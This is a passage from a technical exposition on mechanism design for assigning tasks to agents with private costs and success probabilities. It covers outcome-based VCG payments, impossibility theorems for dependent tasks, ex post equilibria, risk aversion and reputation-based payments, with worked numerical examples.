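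The welfare guarantee is weak. When extra purchases never reduce the buyer's value, Cui and colleagues guarantee welfare of about 0.088 times the value of the best set of purchases, minus that set's full cost and a small error. If the best set were worth 100 and cost 5, the guaranteed welfare would be less than 4 out of a possible 95. This is a worst-case bound, so actual results may be much better. They also assume that sellers always deliver, so the mechanism does not address private success probabilities.

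A centre that insists on efficiency can still reduce its worst loss if agents accept a weaker guarantee against losses of their own. In *The Fiscal Limits of Efficient Trade*, Le, Hämäläinen and Barilla (2026) study markets where someone has to subsidise efficient trade. They keep truthful reporting as a dominant strategy, but require only that an agent who knows its own type, and not the others', expect no loss.

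The two-task problem has the same form as trade between one buyer and one seller. Agent 1's cost c leaves 3 − c to spend on agent 2, so agent 1 corresponds to a buyer with value 3 − c and agent 2 to a seller. Suppose the agents' costs are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 3. MultipleTask costs the centre 0.5 on average and 3 at worst. The mechanism that Le and colleagues find for this kind of problem costs the same on average but only 0.75 at worst.

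This mechanism adjusts each agent's payment according to the other's declaration. Each agent receives an extra 0.375, minus any amount by which the other's declared cost falls below 1.5. If both costs are 0, each agent receives 3 + 0.375 − 1.5 = 1.875 instead of 3. Agents cannot influence their own adjustment, so they still have no reason to lie. But an agent with a cost of 2 also receives 1.875 if its partner's cost is 0, so it loses 0.125 even though it was honest and succeeded. It would agree to take part only before learning its partner's cost, when it still expects to gain about 0.17. The centre also has to know how costs are distributed, which MultipleTask does not require.

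Porter and colleagues propose a different remedy for cases where the centre can check agents' costs after the work.

### Working out assignments and payments

If the centre values tasks separately, it can find the agent with the highest pV − c for each task. This takes a number of steps proportional to the number of agents times the number of tasks. If the centre's values are combinatorial, just listing them may be impractical, because 20 tasks can form more than a million sets.

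Some combinatorial values have a short description, such as "210 if the parcel can reach its destination". But if the centre can buy any set of links in a network, it needs the probability that at least one complete route works. *Mixed Strategies in Combinatorial Agency* (2014) cites a 1983 proof that calculating this probability is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Porter and colleagues describe such assignment problems as often PSPACE-hard, a stronger claim, and point to a related hidden-effort problem by Babaioff, Feldman and Nisan. *Multi-Agent Contracts* (2022) classifies that problem as #P-complete for one family of networks, but notes that a fast algorithm exists when every agent has to succeed.

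Once the centre has an assignment, the expected welfare in the payment rule is easier to estimate. The centre can simulate successes and failures from the declared probabilities and average the resulting welfare. If the completed work is worth at most 210, an estimate from 10,000 simulations will typically be within about 1 of the true value. These random errors average to zero, so they do not affect a risk-neutral agent's incentives as long as the assignment is optimal.

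Using a shortcut to choose the assignment is more dangerous. Nisan and Ronen (2007), in *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms*, show that VCG payments generally stop ensuring truthful reporting when a heuristic replaces the optimal choice. Suppose the outsourcing company gave each project to the contractor with the lowest declared cost but kept the payment rule. A2 would get both projects, and an honest A1 would earn nothing. If A1 declared a cost of 79 for SA, it would get that project under the same contract as before and expect to gain 10. The lie would raise expected welfare from 220 to 230 because it would correct the company's mistake.

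Nisan and Ronen use this feature to design a "second chance" mechanism. Agents declare their types and may also suggest other inputs for the heuristic. A1 could declare its true cost of 100 and ask the company to run the heuristic with 79 as well. The company would judge the new assignment by the declared types, find that it is better, and adopt it. An agent then has no reason to tell a lie it has thought of, since it can suggest the same change openly. It might still gain from a lie that its suggestions do not cover.

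Deng and colleagues keep sellers truthful under fast heuristics by paying each winner the highest price it could have asked and still won. Their method relies on each seller having a single private number, its cost. Porter and colleagues give each agent two private numbers for every task, and note that attempts to combine approximate assignments with truthful payments have rarely succeeded when an agent's private information has more than one dimension.

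## When one agent's task depends on another's success

An agent with an independent task can value its contract using only its own cost and success probability. If it can start only after another agent succeeds, it must also consider that agent's probability of success. For example, an airline cannot carry a parcel that the previous airline has lost.

Porter and colleagues call a task dependent on a set of earlier tasks if nobody can attempt it until all of them have succeeded. The centre knows which tasks depend on which, and the dependencies never form a circle. If an earlier task fails, the agent waiting for it never starts and bears no cost. They pointed out in 2002 that, because of this saved cost, dependence is not just a special case of combined values. A firm that builds half a bridge spends its money even if the other half is never built, but an airline that never receives the parcel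 spends nothing on carrying it.

Let q be the true probability that all the earlier tasks succeed, and r(∅) the payment to an agent that never gets to start. Its expected utility is then

q · [p · r(1) + (1 − p) · r(0) − c] + (1 − q) · r(∅).

The other agents' true types determine q, but the centre and the waiting agent see only what those agents declare. If the waiting agent could instead do a task that depends on nobody else, its better choice may depend on q. A declaration that serves it well when the others are honest may therefore serve it badly when they are not.

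### Four goals that cannot all hold

Porter and colleagues prove that when one task depends on another, no mechanism can simultaneously guarantee dominant-strategy truthfulness, individual rationality, the centre's rationality and efficiency. This holds even if the centre values each task separately.

Their proof uses two tasks. The second depends on the first and is worth 5 to the centre, while the first is worth nothing by itself. The proof needs three possible types for agent 1 and two for agent 2.

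| Type | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1, type A | always succeeds, cost 2 | always succeeds, cost 1 |
| Agent 1, type B | always succeeds, cost 2 | always fails, cost 0 |
| Agent 1, type C | always succeeds, cost 0 | always succeeds, cost 4 |
| Agent 2, reliable | always succeeds, cost 1 | always fails, cost 0 |
| Agent 2, unreliable | always fails, cost 1 | always fails, cost 0 |

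Throughout the argument, agent 2 is unreliable but claims to be reliable.

1. Suppose agent 1 has type B and says so. By the declarations, nobody can do the second task, so an efficient centre assigns nothing. Individual rationality prevents it from charging agent 2, which might really be reliable. The centre therefore has no income, and its own rationality requires it to pay agent 1 at most zero.
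2. If type B claims to be type A, the centre gives the first task to agent 2, which declares the lower cost, and the second to agent 1. Agent 2 fails and agent 1 never starts. Agent 1 receives whatever its contract promises when nothing gets done. This must be at most zero, or type B would lie.
3. An agent 1 that really has type A, and says so, gets the same contract and also never starts. Its utility is at most zero.
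4. If type A claims to be type C, the centre gives it both tasks, since the declared cost is then 4, compared with 5 if agent 2 did the first task. An honest type C would spend 4, so individual rationality requires a payment of at least 4.
5. Type A can do both tasks for 3. It gains at least 1 by lying and nothing by being honest, so truth is not a dominant strategy.

Agent 1's lie frees it from relying on agent 2 and also helps everyone else. If agent 1 reported honestly, agent 2 would spend 1 and fail, for a total welfare of −1. When agent 1 lies, it completes both tasks and total welfare is 2.

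### Letting the centre lose money does not help

When values are combined but tasks do not depend on each other, the centre can achieve truthfulness in dominant strategies, individual rationality and efficiency if it accepts losses. A second theorem of Porter and colleagues shows that when values are combined and tasks do depend on each other, no mechanism can guarantee all three, even if the centre accepts losses.

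The proof, which is only a sketch, uses three tasks. The centre gets 3 if a parcel arrives, and the parcel can take one of two routes, either task 1 followed by task 2 or task 3 alone. Only agent 1 can do task 1, and only agent 2 can do tasks 2 and 3. Agent 1 declares that it always succeeds at no cost. Agent 2 can then choose the route through its own declaration.

Suppose agent 2 always succeeds, has a cost of 1 for task 2 and 2 for task 3, and receives 3 if the parcel arrives and nothing otherwise. It earns 2 from the shared route if agent 1 succeeds and 0 if agent 1 fails, and it earns 1 from carrying the parcel alone. If agent 1 reported honestly, agent 2 should do the same and get the shared route. If agent 1 in fact always fails, agent 2 should exaggerate its cost for task 2 so that it is assigned to carry the parcel alone.

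Other payments have the same problem. Agent 2 bears the cost of task 2 only when agent 1 succeeds, so no fixed payments can leave agent 2 equally well off whether agent 1 succeeds or fails, for every cost agent 2 might have. Whenever agent 2's payoffs in these two cases differ, some cost for task 3 makes the solo route better for agent 2 than one case and worse than the other. Agent 2's best declaration then depends on agent 1's true reliability.

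This argument doesn't depend on individual rationality, and types A and C in the table are enough to show that combined values aren't essential either. Agent 2 again falsely claims to be reliable. Let s be agent 1's payment when it declares type C and completes both tasks, and let r be its payment when it declares type A and no task is completed.

- Type A gets r if it is honest and s − 3 if it claims to be type C, so honesty requires r ≥ s − 3.
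- Type C gets s − 4 if it is honest and r if it claims to be type A, so honesty requires r ≤ s − 4.

No payments satisfy both conditions, so efficiency and dominant-strategy truthfulness conflict by themselves, even if the centre values each task separately, can run at a loss and can force agents to take part. This result is stronger than either theorem.

### Honesty as the best response to honesty

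Porter and colleagues respond by weakening the first goal from dominant strategies to an ex post equilibrium, in which telling the truth only has to be an agent's best response when the other agents also tell the truth. They wrote in the 2002 paper that this kind of equilibrium had no formal name.

To state the condition exactly, let θ be an agent's true type, t the others' true types and b the others' declarations. The agent's expected utility from declaring a is now U(a, b; θ, t), with t included because the others' real reliability matters. Truthful reporting is an ex post equilibrium if, for every agent,

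U(θ, t; θ, t) ≥ U(θ′, t; θ, t) for all θ, θ′ and t.

The others' declarations equal their true types on both sides. The three kinds of guarantee differ in when they make truth a best response.

| Guarantee | What the others declare | What types the others have |
|---|---|---|
| Dominant strategies | anything | any |
| Ex post equilibrium | the truth | any |
| Bayesian equilibrium | the truth | an average over the agent's beliefs |

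*Ex-Post Equilibrium and VCG Mechanisms* (2012) notes that in an ex post equilibrium, an agent would have no reason to change its strategy even after learning everybody's valuation. This makes the equilibrium close to one in dominant strategies, but the agent still needs confidence that the others will be honest.

When tasks are independent, truthful reporting that satisfies the ex post condition is also a dominant strategy. An agent's utility then depends on what the others declare, not on their true types. Any declaration could be true, so if honesty is best whenever the others report truthfully, it is best whatever they declare. This reasoning fails when one task depends on another, because the same declaration can come from an agent that will succeed or from one that will not.

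Auction theorists meet the same problem when one bidder's information affects what an item is worth to another. *Interdependent Values without Single-Crossing* (2018) says that truthful reporting cannot be a dominant strategy in such auctions, since one bidder's false report could make the auctioneer overcharge another. Feng and Wu (2026), in *Ex Post Strategy-Proofness*, show that it sometimes can be. In their example, two bidders each have a type drawn from equally spaced values between 0 and 1, and each values an item at its own type plus β times the other's. If β is no larger than the gap between neighbouring values, the auction can favour higher types and still make truthful reporting best for each bidder, whatever the other's type and report.

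Suppose the steps are 0.1 but β is 0.2. A buyer of type 0.6 values the item at 0.6 if its rival has type 0, while a buyer of type 0.5 values it at 0.7 if its rival has type 1. Any price the first buyer would always pay is one the second would sometimes pay, so the auction has to treat them alike. Costs and probabilities in the task model can take any value in a range, which is the hardest case for Feng and Wu. However, their payments depend only on reports, while a centre that sees which tasks succeeded can also base payments on those outcomes.

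### Paying for everyone's actual results

MultipleTask paid an agent for its own results and filled in the other agents' results from their declarations. The revised mechanism, Ex-Post-MultipleTask, uses the actual results of all agents. The centre still chooses the assignment with the highest declared expected welfare, but it now pays agent i

(value of all completed tasks − the other agents' costs for tasks they attempted) − W*(−i).

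The record of completed tasks shows which tasks the agents could attempt. The centre takes the cost of each attempt from the declarations.

To see why honesty is an equilibrium, suppose the other agents are honest. Subtracting agent i's own cost from its payment gives its utility in any outcome:

(value of all completed tasks − all agents' costs) − W*(−i).

The term in brackets is the total welfare actually achieved. On average, agent i therefore gets the expected welfare of the chosen assignment minus an amount it cannot influence. If agent i is honest, the centre knows everyone's true type and chooses the assignment with the highest expected welfare, so a lie cannot lead to a better one.

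Individual rationality holds, as it did for a single task, because the centre could always leave agent i idle and expect W*(−i). As with MultipleTask, truthful reporting and individual rationality still hold with combined values, but the centre's own rationality does not.

The proof works only if the other agents declare their probabilities truthfully. The centre uses those declared probabilities to choose the assignment, but agent i's payment depends on how often the others actually succeed. If their declared probabilities differ from their true ones, the centre may not choose the assignment that pays agent i most. False costs do not cause this problem, because the centre uses the same declared costs for both the assignment and the payment.

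### A parcel with two possible routes

Porter and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a small network. The centre gets V = 20 if a parcel reaches its destination. The upper route is a single edge that works with probability 0.1. The lower route has two edges in sequence that each work with probability 0.5. Every attempt costs 1. Agent 1 owns the upper edge and the first lower edge, and agent 2 owns the second lower edge. The centre can buy one route or none.

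The upper route has an expected welfare of 0.1 × 20 − 1 = 1. (The paper prints 0.2 in this calculation, but its answer of 1 requires 0.1.) The lower route succeeds with probability 0.25, and agent 2 has to attempt its edge only half the time, so the expected welfare is 0.25 × 20 − 1 − 0.5 = 3.5 and the centre chooses this route.

Without agent 2, the centre would use the upper route and expect 1, so W*(−2) is 1. If the parcel arrives, agent 2 receives 20 minus agent 1's cost of 1 and minus W*(−2), which is 20 − 1 − 1 = 18. If it does not arrive, agent 2 pays 2. Without agent 1, neither route exists, so W*(−1) is zero.

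| What happens | Probability | Agent 2's payment | Agent 2's utility | Agent 1's utility | Centre's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both edges work | 0.25 | 18 | 17 | 18 | −17 |
| Only the first works | 0.25 | −2 | −3 | −2 | 3 |
| The first fails | 0.5 | −2 | −2 | −1 | 2 |
| Average | | 3 | 2.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 |

Agent 2's expected utility is 2.5, the amount it adds to expected welfare (3.5 − 1). But half the time it pays a fine of 2 without having touched the parcel. The centre expects to lose 2.5, because the route needs both agents and each is credited with most of the route's value.

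Now suppose the first lower edge never works, but agent 1 declares a probability of 0.5. The centre still chooses the lower route, the parcel never reaches agent 2, and an honest agent 2 always loses 2. It would do better to declare p = 0 for its own edge. The centre would then use the upper route, and agent 2's expected utility would rise to zero. (By the formula, agent 2 would still receive 18 if the upper edge worked and pay 2 if it did not. The centre could replace this gamble with a payment of exactly zero without changing what an honest agent expects when the others are honest.)

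More generally, if the first edge actually works with probability q, an honest agent 2 expects 9q − 2 from the lower route. Agent 1 can therefore exaggerate a little without hurting agent 2, but if q is below 2/9 (about 0.22), agent 2 expects a loss and would rather not take part. Agent 2 may also have a reason to lie when agent 1 understates its probability. If the first edge works half the time but agent 1 declares 0.2, the centre chooses the upper route when agent 2 is honest. Agent 2 can gain 2.5 by falsely declaring that its own edge never fails, which makes the centre choose the lower route.

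Agent 1 has no good reason to tell the first of these lies. If its lower edge never works, it has an expected utility of 1 from the upper route when it is honest, and it loses 1 when it lies. The danger to agent 2 comes from careless, mistaken or malicious partners.

In this small network, a different contract would remove the danger. The centre could charge agent 2 a fee of 4 only when the first edge works, instead of 2 every time. Agent 2 would then receive 16 if the parcel arrived, pay 4 if its own edge failed and pay nothing if the parcel never reached it. It would still expect 2.5 if agent 1 was honest, and whether it wanted the job would not depend on agent 1's true reliability. The centre could also pay agent 1 9 whenever the first lower edge worked, regardless of the second, or 20 if agent 1 was using the upper edge and that worked. Truthful reporting would then be a dominant strategy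 for both agents. This is possible because agent 2, which has to wait, has no other useful work, and agent 1 never waits. The impossibility proofs need an agent that may have to wait for another but could also do something else, such as both tasks itself.

### Agents that may refuse to do their part

In the models discussed so far, agents fail only through bad luck. Porter and colleagues could not extend Ex-Post-MultipleTask to deliberate failure, which Zhang and de Weerdt (2009) address in *Creating incentives to prevent intentional execution failures*. In their model, an agent always succeeds if it is able and willing to do its part, but only the agent knows whether it will do so.

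In one example, agent 1 has a goal worth 10 to it. To reach the goal, agent 1 must first take a step that costs 8, and agent 2 must then take one that costs 1. An ordinary VCG mechanism pays agent 2 the difference between 10 and 8. If agent 2 gets this 2 whether or not it takes its step, it gains 1 by working and 2 by doing nothing. If it does nothing, agent 1 has spent 8 without reaching its goal.

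Payment after the work removes this temptation, but it does not make honesty a dominant strategy. Zhang and de Weerdt state that no efficient mechanism can make honesty dominant, even if payments wait for the outcome and the centre can identify every agent that deliberately fails. The result holds even without requiring individual rationality or the centre's rationality. Their short paper omits the proof, but the argument with types A and C also works here, because an agent 2 that promises to do the first task and then refuses leaves agent 1 in the same position as an agent 2 that always fails.

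One mechanism does work in an ex post equilibrium. If every agent does the work it promised, the centre uses VCG payments. If an agent fails, it pays a penalty at least as large as the most it could have gained, and the centre compensates the others. When the others are honest, an agent that promises work it will not do gets caught and loses money. After any other lie, the ordinary VCG payments apply, and under those lying does not help.

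The compensation gives truthful agents a stronger guarantee than individual rationality does in Ex-Post-MultipleTask. Zhang and de Weerdt call a mechanism strongly individually rational if a truthful agent never has negative utility, even when other agents lie. In the example, agent 1 would get back the 8 it had spent if agent 2 refused to work.

Somebody has to fund these payments, and an agent that owes a large penalty may leave without paying. A longer companion paper, *Creating incentives to prevent execution failures*, therefore proposes that each agent pay a deposit before work starts. The deposit must cover at least the difference between the best and worst results the agent could get, so an agent that claims it can make everyone else's goals achievable may have to deposit the full value of those goals. The paper also shows why compensation cannot make truth a dominant strategy. In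 its example, agent 1 chooses between two plans that will both fail because its partners have lied. The compensation for the first plan must be at least as high as for the second to keep one possible type of agent 1 honest, but at least 1 lower to keep another type honest. Truth becomes a dominant strategy only if the centre can verify every agent's private information during the work.

The penalties also depend on the assumption that willing agents never fail. In the parcel network, an honest agent 1 would lose the parcel on the first lower edge half the time, and the centre could not tell that loss from a refusal. If it charged the penalty for every failure, honest but unreliable agents might not take part. If it never charged the penalty, agents could shirk and blame bad luck. Zhang and de Weerdt leave open whether any mechanism can handle both kinds of failure.

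## Risk aversion and reliability that others know about

The mechanisms described so far assume that agents care only about average gains and that each agent alone knows how reliable it is. Porter and colleagues leave risk aversion to future research. The centre can no longer count on hiring the best agent if agents are risk-averse. It can still hire the best agent when agents know about each other's reliability, but it has to pay agents that do no work.

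### How a cautious agent sees its contract

Economists describe an agent's attitude to risk with a utility function u. The agent ranks gambles by the average of u(x), where x is its net gain, instead of the average of x itself. Suppose agent 3 has the function

u(x) = −exp(−x/100).

This function flattens as x rises, so a loss hurts the agent more than an equal gain helps it. An agent with this function would only just accept a coin toss that wins it 100 or loses it 49.

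Under the single-task contract, agent 3 gains 40 with probability 0.9 and loses 170 with probability 0.1. Its average utility is

−0.9 × exp(−0.4) − 0.1 × exp(1.7) = −1.15.

A certain gain of x gives the same utility when exp(−x/100) = 1.15, which makes x about −14. The contract brings an average gain of 19, but agent 3 values it the same as a sure loss of 14. Individual rationality fails because agent 3 would refuse the contract if it could. Truthfulness fails too, because if an honest declaration committed agent 3 to the contract, it would do better to declare that it was certain to fail.

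The damage depends on the size of the stakes relative to the agent's risk tolerance. If V and all the costs were a tenth as large, the contract would be worth 1.7 to the same agent, close to the contract's average of 1.9. With the original stakes, an agent with 150 instead of 100 in its utility function would be almost indifferent between accepting the contract and declining it.

The rising-fee auction works better than the direct mechanism with risk-averse agents, because they do not have to report a cost and a probability. Whatever an agent's attitude to risk, its dominant strategy is to stay until the fee makes the contract no better than having no contract. Suppose all three agents have the utility function above. Agent 1 leaves at a fee of 28 and agent 3 at 96. Agent 2 always succeeds, so it bears no risk and would stay until 110. It therefore wins at a fee of 96. No agent has a reason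 to behave differently, but the task goes to an agent worth 110 instead of one worth 129.

If the centre knew agent 3's utility function, it could compensate the agent for the risk by adding 33 to both payments, which would make the contract worth 19 to agent 3 again. But an agent that always succeeds at a cost of 120 could then claim agent 3's type, receive 133 and keep 13. Hiring that agent would bring an expected welfare of only 90, compared with 110 from agent 2.

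No other contract solves this problem. For agents with this utility function, the graph of a contract's worth against p curves upwards, because agents that almost always succeed bear little risk, or is flat if the contract pays the same for success and failure. The highest cost at which the centre should hire an agent is pV − W*(−i), which rises in a straight line with p. A contract whose graph meets this line at some p between the ends of the range must lie above it at some nearby p, where the contract attracts agents that the centre should not hire. So with these agents, no truthful mechanism that pays losers nothing can always choose the agent with the highest pV − c, even if it offers a menu of contracts.

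### Which valuations allow payment by outcome

Zhao and colleagues prove a general theorem about the limits of paying by outcome. Agents in their model may care about each other's tasks, so an agent's value for an assignment can depend on everyone's success probabilities. For example, a passenger's value for a lift depends on how likely the driver is to complete the trip.

Write v for one agent's value, given everybody's success probabilities. The theorem requires that, for every agent j,

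v = p_j · v(j succeeds) + (1 − p_j) · v(j fails),

with the other agents' probabilities held fixed. Zhao and colleagues call such a valuation multilinear. If a parcel needs two carriers, a value of p₁ × p₂ meets the condition, because it is linear in each probability separately. A value of p₁² × p₂ does not.

By the theorem, Porter and colleagues' outcome-based payments, extended to this model, are ex post truthful for all types if and only if every agent's valuation is multilinear.

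The proof that the condition is sufficient follows the argument for Ex-Post-MultipleTask, with one added step. Agent j's payment now depends on whether j succeeds, so its average over success and failure must equal the others' expected welfare minus a sum that j cannot influence. This holds because the others' valuations are linear in p_j. Honesty is then j's best response when the others are honest.

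The new step fails when a valuation is not linear. Suppose a passenger dislikes uncertainty and values a lift at 100p², where p is the probability that the driver completes the trip. For this driver, p = 0.5, and the attempt costs 30 whether or not it succeeds. The lift is worth 25 to the passenger, so it would reduce total welfare by 5, and an efficient centre should not arrange it.

The mechanism pays the driver 100 for success and nothing for failure, because those are the passenger's values when p is 1 and 0. The driver therefore expects a payment of 50, twice what the lift is worth to the passenger. If the driver declares p = 1, the centre expects a welfare of 70 and arranges the lift, so the driver gains 20 on average by lying.

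The general proof that the condition is necessary uses the same gap. If some agent's valuation is not linear in p_j, agent j's average payment differs from the others' true expected welfare by some amount δ, which can vary between assignments. Agent j then wants to maximise total welfare plus δ. Zhao and colleagues adjust j's own valuation until one assignment is slightly better for total welfare but another is better once δ is included, so j will lie to get the second. This shows only that some types will lie, and a nonlinear valuation may do no harm for other types.

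A multilinear valuation treats an uncertain attempt as worth the average of success and failure, so Zhao and colleagues describe multilinearity as risk neutrality. But this condition concerns the value of completed tasks, and their model separately assumes that agents are risk neutral about money. The theorem doesn't cover the cautious agent 3 because that agent dislikes variation in its own pay. Zhao and colleagues conclude that agents who are not risk neutral need different mechanisms, and give the example of a rider who would avoid an unreliable driver for an important trip.

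### When agents know about each other

A contractor's rivals and former partners may know things about its reliability that it does not know or would not admit. Ramchurn and colleagues therefore let every agent hold an opinion about every agent's reliability, including its own. An agent's true success probability is a weighted average of the opinions about it, and the centre knows the weights. Each agent declares its cost and all its opinions.

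In their example, two agents can attempt a task worth V = 1. Attempts cost nothing, and both agents' opinions have equal weight.

| | Probability that agent 1 succeeds | Probability that agent 2 succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1's opinion | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Agent 2's opinion | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.7 | 0.8 |

Agent 2 should get the task. Suppose the centre adapts the single-task mechanism by choosing the agent with the highest average and working out the winner's fee without using the winner's opinions. If agent 1 is honest, agent 2 wins and agent 1 gets nothing.

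Agent 1 can do better by lying about agent 2. If it declares that agent 2 is certain to fail, agent 2's average drops to 0.3 and agent 1 wins. Agent 1's fee is 0.6 because the only remaining evidence about agent 2 is agent 2's opinion of itself, which is 0.6. Agent 1 therefore receives 0.4 on success and pays 0.6 on failure. It succeeds with probability 0.7, so it gains 0.1 on average, while expected welfare falls from 0.8 to 0.7.

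In the original mechanism, the fee equals what the best rival is worth, so an agent wants to win only if it is worth more than that rival. Here agent 2 is worth 0.8, but agent 1 pays only 0.6 for displacing it. The centre could correct the fee by including agent 1's opinion of agent 2, but agent 1 could then lower its own fee by giving a falsely low opinion.

### Paying the losers too

Ramchurn and colleagues solve this by giving every agent a stake in the result, whoever does the work. If agent i gets the task, the payments are as follows, where ĉᵢ is agent i's declared cost.

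| | Payment on success | Payment on failure |
|---|---|---|
| Winner i | V − Bᵢ | −Bᵢ |
| Any other agent k | V − ĉᵢ − Bₖ | −ĉᵢ − Bₖ |

The deduction B may differ between agents, but an agent's declaration cannot affect its own B. The winner bears the cost of the attempt, and the rule subtracts the same cost from each loser's payment. So if the winner has declared its cost truthfully, every agent's expected utility is the expected welfare from the chosen assignment, minus its B.

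In the example, agent 1 now expects 0.8 − B if agent 2 does the work and 0.7 − B if it does the work itself. The slander therefore lowers its expected payoff by 0.1, instead of raising it by 0.1 as before. A false opinion can still change who gets the task, but not how often that agent succeeds, and agent 1's pay depends on the actual result.

Whether honesty is a dominant strategy depends on how agents treat each other's declarations. Ramchurn and colleagues mainly assume that each agent calculates success probabilities as if the others' declared opinions were true, which makes honesty dominant. If agents allow for lies, honesty is only an ex post equilibrium. Suppose agent 2 believes its own chance of success is 0.2 but declares 0.6. Its true average is 0.6, below agent 1's 0.7. If agent 1 knows about the lie, it gains by understating agent 2's chance and taking the task itself, which also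 raises expected welfare by 0.1.

Ramchurn and colleagues place no restriction on the formula for combining opinions, whereas Zhao and colleagues state that it must be multilinear, like a weighted average or a product. They omit the proof, and the condition seems unnecessary for a single task. Suppose an agent's true success probability is the lowest opinion anyone holds of it, which is not a multilinear formula. If the others are honest, each agent's expected payoff is still total welfare minus a constant, and its declaration can affect this payoff only by changing who gets the task.

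### How much to deduct

A high B saves the centre money but may deter agents from taking part. Ramchurn and colleagues illustrate this with two agents whose opinions are each 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8. Attempts again cost nothing, and V = 1. With B = 0.6, each agent receives 0.4 if the task succeeds and pays 0.6 if it fails. The chosen agent succeeds with probability at least 0.6, so neither agent expects a loss.

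Now suppose opinions can be as low as 0.3. If all of them were 0.3, each agent would expect to lose 0.3 with B = 0.6. To keep them participating, the centre would have to lower B to 0.3, making the payments 0.7 on success and −0.3 on failure.

| B | Probability of success | Each agent expects | Centre expects to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
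| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.2 |

With the lower B, the centre may pay 1 on average for a task whose expected value is 0.8. It also keeps less when the agents are more reliable, because each of the two agents receives the full increase in welfare. More agents make this worse. With ten agents, B = 0.6 and a success probability of 0.8, the centre would pay 2 on average.

It may therefore prefer to keep B at 0.6 and do without the least reliable agents. Ramchurn and colleagues suggest that full participation suits a buyer with aims beyond profit, such as a government that wants the best infrastructure and also wants construction firms to survive.

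The centre can reduce its payments by making an agent's B depend on the other agents' declarations. Ramchurn and colleagues set Bᵢ at the highest expected welfare possible without hiring agent i, assuming agent i holds the opinions that make this figure lowest. Agent i cannot influence this amount. It also cannot expect a loss if everyone is honest, because its real opinions and its availability cannot make expected welfare lower than this worst case.

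In the slander example, if opinions can be anywhere between 0 and 1, the rule sets B at 0.3 for both agents. Agent 1's deduction is the average of agent 2's opinion of itself, 0.6, and the worst opinion agent 1 could hold, 0. The centre then pays each agent 0.5 on average and loses 0.2 overall. If the centre knew that no opinion could be below 0.6, it could set B at 0.6 and expect to keep 0.4. The cost of full participation depends heavily on the worst opinion that anyone might hold, even if nobody holds it.

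Paying everyone by the result also gives the centre a stronger reason to lie about that result. With two agents and B = 0.6, the centre pays out 0.8 after a success and collects 1.2 after a failure, so it would gain 2 by reporting a success as a failure. That is twice the value of the task, whereas the same lie in the single-task mechanism would gain it V. Ramchurn and colleagues reply that a buyer will want its contractors to stay solvent for the next job. They acknowledge, however, that when business is repeated, an agent might accept losses in early rounds to damage a rival's reputation.

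They extend the mechanism to many buyers and tasks, which makes the best assignment much harder to find because each task's value depends on who performs it. With 20 buyers and 15 contractors, their program took up to 34 seconds for 5 tasks, 40 minutes for 8 and three days for 10. In one such example, they show that the completed tasks are worth more in total than the centre pays out, and conclude that the centre always profits. But this value goes to the buyers, so the centre profits only if it shares in their gains, as a film company would if the buyers were its own business units.

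### Why payment by outcome avoids an impossibility result

Agents have interdependent values when one agent's information affects what a decision is worth to others. *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 2001) shows that efficient mechanisms rarely exist for such agents if payments depend only on reports. The result holds even if honesty only has to be an agent's best choice on average, given its beliefs about the others. A 1999 version of the paper makes clear that it also holds if the mechanism can run at a loss.

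One of their theorems covers an agent whose information matters to others and to the best decision, but not to the agent itself, such as agent 1's opinion of agent 2. Suppose two versions of agent 1 differ only in this opinion, one rating agent 2 at 1 and the other at 0. If payments depend only on reports, both versions care only about their payment and their chance of getting the task, and they value every combination of the two equally. Both therefore prefer the same report, except at a few particular costs where two reports are equally attractive. So agent 1's chance of getting the task cannot depend on its opinion of agent 2, even though efficiency requires it to. The conflict arises because agent 1 cares whether it gets the task. An agent with no interest in the decision would have no reason to lie, so the centre could just ask it.

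Jehiel and Moldovanu's main theorem covers cases where the information also affects the agent that holds it. If this information has several dimensions, such as a separate success probability for each task, efficiency requires its effects on the agent to be in the same proportion as its effects on everybody together. For example, if an agent gains 1 from completing task A and 2 from completing task B, task B must also be worth exactly twice as much as task A to the whole group. This is so rare that they treat efficiency as generally impossible. If each agent's information has only one dimension, a much weaker condition is enough.

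Payment by outcome removes the premise of these theorems. Under the rule of Ramchurn and colleagues, agent 1 receives 1 more if agent 2 succeeds than if it fails. If agent 1 rates agent 2 at 1, it gives agent 2 an overall success probability of 0.8, so the difference is worth 0.8 to agent 1. If it rates agent 2 at 0, the difference is worth only 0.3. What agent 1 knows about agent 2 now affects its own expected pay, so the centre can get agent 1 to report differently in the two cases.

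Jehiel and Moldovanu also assume that agents' information is independent, which they call their most restrictive assumption. It may not hold for opinions about a contractor, since people who have seen the same work will tend to agree. Jehiel and Moldovanu suspect that efficiency is sometimes possible when information is correlated, but warn that the known mechanisms for that case may need unlimited payments.

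*Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations* (Mezzetti, 2004) avoids the impossibility in another way. Earlier results had implicitly assumed that agents cannot observe how much they gain or lose from the decision. In Mezzetti's mechanism, agents first report their information and the centre makes its decision. They then observe and report their own gain or loss, and each agent's payment depends on what the others report at this second stage. An agent's second report does not affect its own payment, so the agent is indifferent between lying and telling the truth at that stage.

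Ramchurn and colleagues' mechanism needs only one round of reports because everyone can see whether the task succeeded and no agent directly gains or loses from another agent's work. If only the buyer could judge the result, the mechanism would need a second report, and the buyer would gain by reporting a failure.

### Agents that cannot describe their own type

An agent may know too little about its own type to report it accurately. In the single-task mechanism, a risk-neutral agent that is unsure of p can declare its average estimate, though it may lose money if that estimate is too high. *Mechanism design with uncertain inputs (to err is human, to forgive divine)* (Feige and Tennenholtz, 2011) shows that uncertainty can be much more harmful in a setting without payments.

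They study players who each want a single machine to finish their job before a common deadline. Each player tells the scheduler how long its job will take, and the scheduler tries to finish as many jobs as possible. If players know the lengths exactly, the scheduler can run the shortest jobs first and give each one the time its owner reported. Honesty is then a dominant strategy, because a player who reports too short a time has its job stopped before it finishes, and one who reports too long a time can only delay its own job.

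This changes when players are unsure how long their jobs will take. Owners of short jobs ask for extra time in case they have underestimated. Owners of long jobs expect to miss the deadline anyway, so they lose nothing by claiming that their jobs are short. The scheduler may then start with the long jobs, stop each one too early and finish none.

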